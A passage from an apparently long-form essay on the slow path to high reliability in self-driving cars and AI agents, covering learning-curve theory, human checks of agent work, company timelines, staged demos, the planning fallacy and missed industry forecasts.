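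Theory gives Patel some support. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied networks trained on artificial data built up from parts, some much rarer than others. The rare parts eventually slowed networks learning to classify examples exactly as they slow Hutter's memoriser. But their rarity did not affect the long-run rate of improvement when networks learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do. Real text and traffic are much messier than these data.

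The evidence from practice is mixed. Waymo opened its later cities far faster than Phoenix, as Patel's comparison predicts. But Dolgov said that a general vision-language model retrained to drive is still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs, so general knowledge appears to shorten the early part of the work more than the rest. For agents, METR's measurements of task length suggest fast, broad improvement, while the Princeton team found that consistency improved much more slowly. A company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know which finding better describes its own tasks.

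### Doing less, and asking for help

Builders can also avoid the hardest nines by narrowing the job, as the makers of Météo and automatic landing did. *Five Nine Problems* describes the general method, which is to handle the easy half of the cases perfectly and pass the rest to something else. This works only if the system recognises nearly every case it can't handle.

If 1% of trips contain such a case and the owner can accept one failure in 100,000 trips, the car has to recognise 99.9% of these cases. A detector that accurate would be enough for 99.999% reliability overall, but in Koopman's view, learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these situations.

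He considers remote assistants essential to today's robotaxis. He adds that an assistant has to understand what is happening, must have enough time and control to fix it, and will sometimes make a mistake that the car can't catch. A power cut tests all of this at once. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut.

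Karpathy raised a related objection in the interview, saying of the people who drove these cars that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Its cars now go about 200 miles between requests for help, so the software clearly does most of the driving. His point is much stronger against a service whose cars need help every few miles, as Cruise's reportedly did.

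The same calculation applies to people who check an agent's work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that a person checks every *k* steps, often enough that a stretch without a check succeeds with probability *R*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, then

k = log R ÷ log p,

rounded down. For R = 90%, an agent that is right 99% of the time needs a check every 10 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time needs one every 105.

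The paper argues that human effort therefore stays proportional to the length of the task, and that better agents reduce it only slowly. The first claim is true for any fixed agent, but the second doesn't follow from the paper's own assumptions. The paper takes from Karpathy the premise that each nine of reliability needs equal effort, and by this formula each nine cuts the number of checks about tenfold, so the need for human checks would fall quickly as agents improve.

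### Were later companies faster?

If the gap came entirely from the nature of driving, a company starting later would need about as long as the first. Waymo took nearly 12 years from the start of Google's project to a driverless service open to the public. Cruise gave its first driverless rides after about eight years. Tesla ran its first robotaxis without a monitor in January 2026, a little over nine years after it began selling Full Self-Driving.

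Chinese companies were somewhat quicker. Baidu began work on driverless cars in 2013 and won permission in August 2022 to charge for rides with no human driver in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Pony AI started at the end of 2016, and by 2023 its cars were carrying passengers in Beijing and Guangzhou with no one at the wheel. Zoox, founded in 2014, was slower than the other newcomers and opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025.

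Several newcomers saved between two and five years because they could hire people who had already done the work elsewhere, buy cheaper sensors and use neural networks from the start. That part of Waymo's delay probably came from being first.

The comparison makes the newcomers look better than it should because it leaves out the companies that gave up, including Uber, Lyft, Apple and the Ford-backed Argo AI. It also treats every driverless service as equally reliable, and the Chinese operators have published nothing as detailed as the crash reports that American operators must file. A company can start sooner by accepting more failures or serving a smaller area. Even so, no company went from its first prototype to a public driverless service in the two or three years that early demonstrations had led people to expect.

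### Staged demos and optimistic plans

Perhaps those expectations were the real problem. In October 2016 a self-driving truck from Otto, which Uber had just bought, carried a load of beer 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while the driver sat in the back of the cab. The truck had a police escort, and Otto released a polished video. Uber closed its self-driving truck programme less than two years later.

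A company that makes such a video can also repeat the drive until it goes well. A car with a 50% chance of finishing the route needs two attempts on average, and one with a 10% chance needs ten. Viewers can't tell these cars from a reliable one unless the company says how many attempts it made. Companies have a motive to show their best attempt when they are raising money, and Karpathy blamed fundraising for much of the hype about AI, though a good demo can also be an honest report of progress.

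People misjudge their own projects even with nobody to impress. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a test on 37 students who were finishing their theses:

| | Average days to finish |
|---|---|
| The students' best guess | 33.9 |
| Their guess if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
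| What it took | 55.5 |

Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In a later experiment in the same series, students who first had to relate a new assignment to their experience of earlier ones did not underestimate how long it would take. People predicting for somebody else tended to be too pessimistic.

The theses took 1.6 times as long as the best guess. Brin's "count on one hand" in September 2012 allowed at most five years, and the public got a driverless service after eight, also 1.6 times as long. In April 2019 Musk expected robotaxis by the end of 2020 at the latest, but the first ones without a monitor took about four times as long. Ordinary optimism could explain an error the size of Brin's, but hardly one as large as Musk's.

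Neither bias nor salesmanship explains why the work took so long. If Brin had forecast eight years, people would have been less disappointed, but Waymo's engineers would still have had the same faults to find. Bad forecasts can do damage when investors plan for five years and lose patience in the eighth year.

The rest of the car industry forecast no better. Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, recalls a New York Times article from 2016 that opened with the words "Autonomous cars have arrived." These are some of the dates that companies gave:

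| Who, and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | by 2020 it sold driver assistance that a person must supervise |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015 | his son, then 11, wouldn't need a driving licence at 16 | people still need one |
| Ford, 2016 | a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers, for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, which was building the software, closed in 2022 |
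| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |

These companies were competing for investors and engineers, and a cautious date would have made both harder to attract. They also tended to forecast a product without saying where it would work. Waymo opened a driverless service in 2020, but only around one suburb of Phoenix.

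Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more careful in January 2017. He said nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, but that several manufacturers would likely have driverless cars working in specific places within a decade. Both forecasts have held up well so far, and he had much the same technical knowledge as the people who promised driverless cars by 2020.
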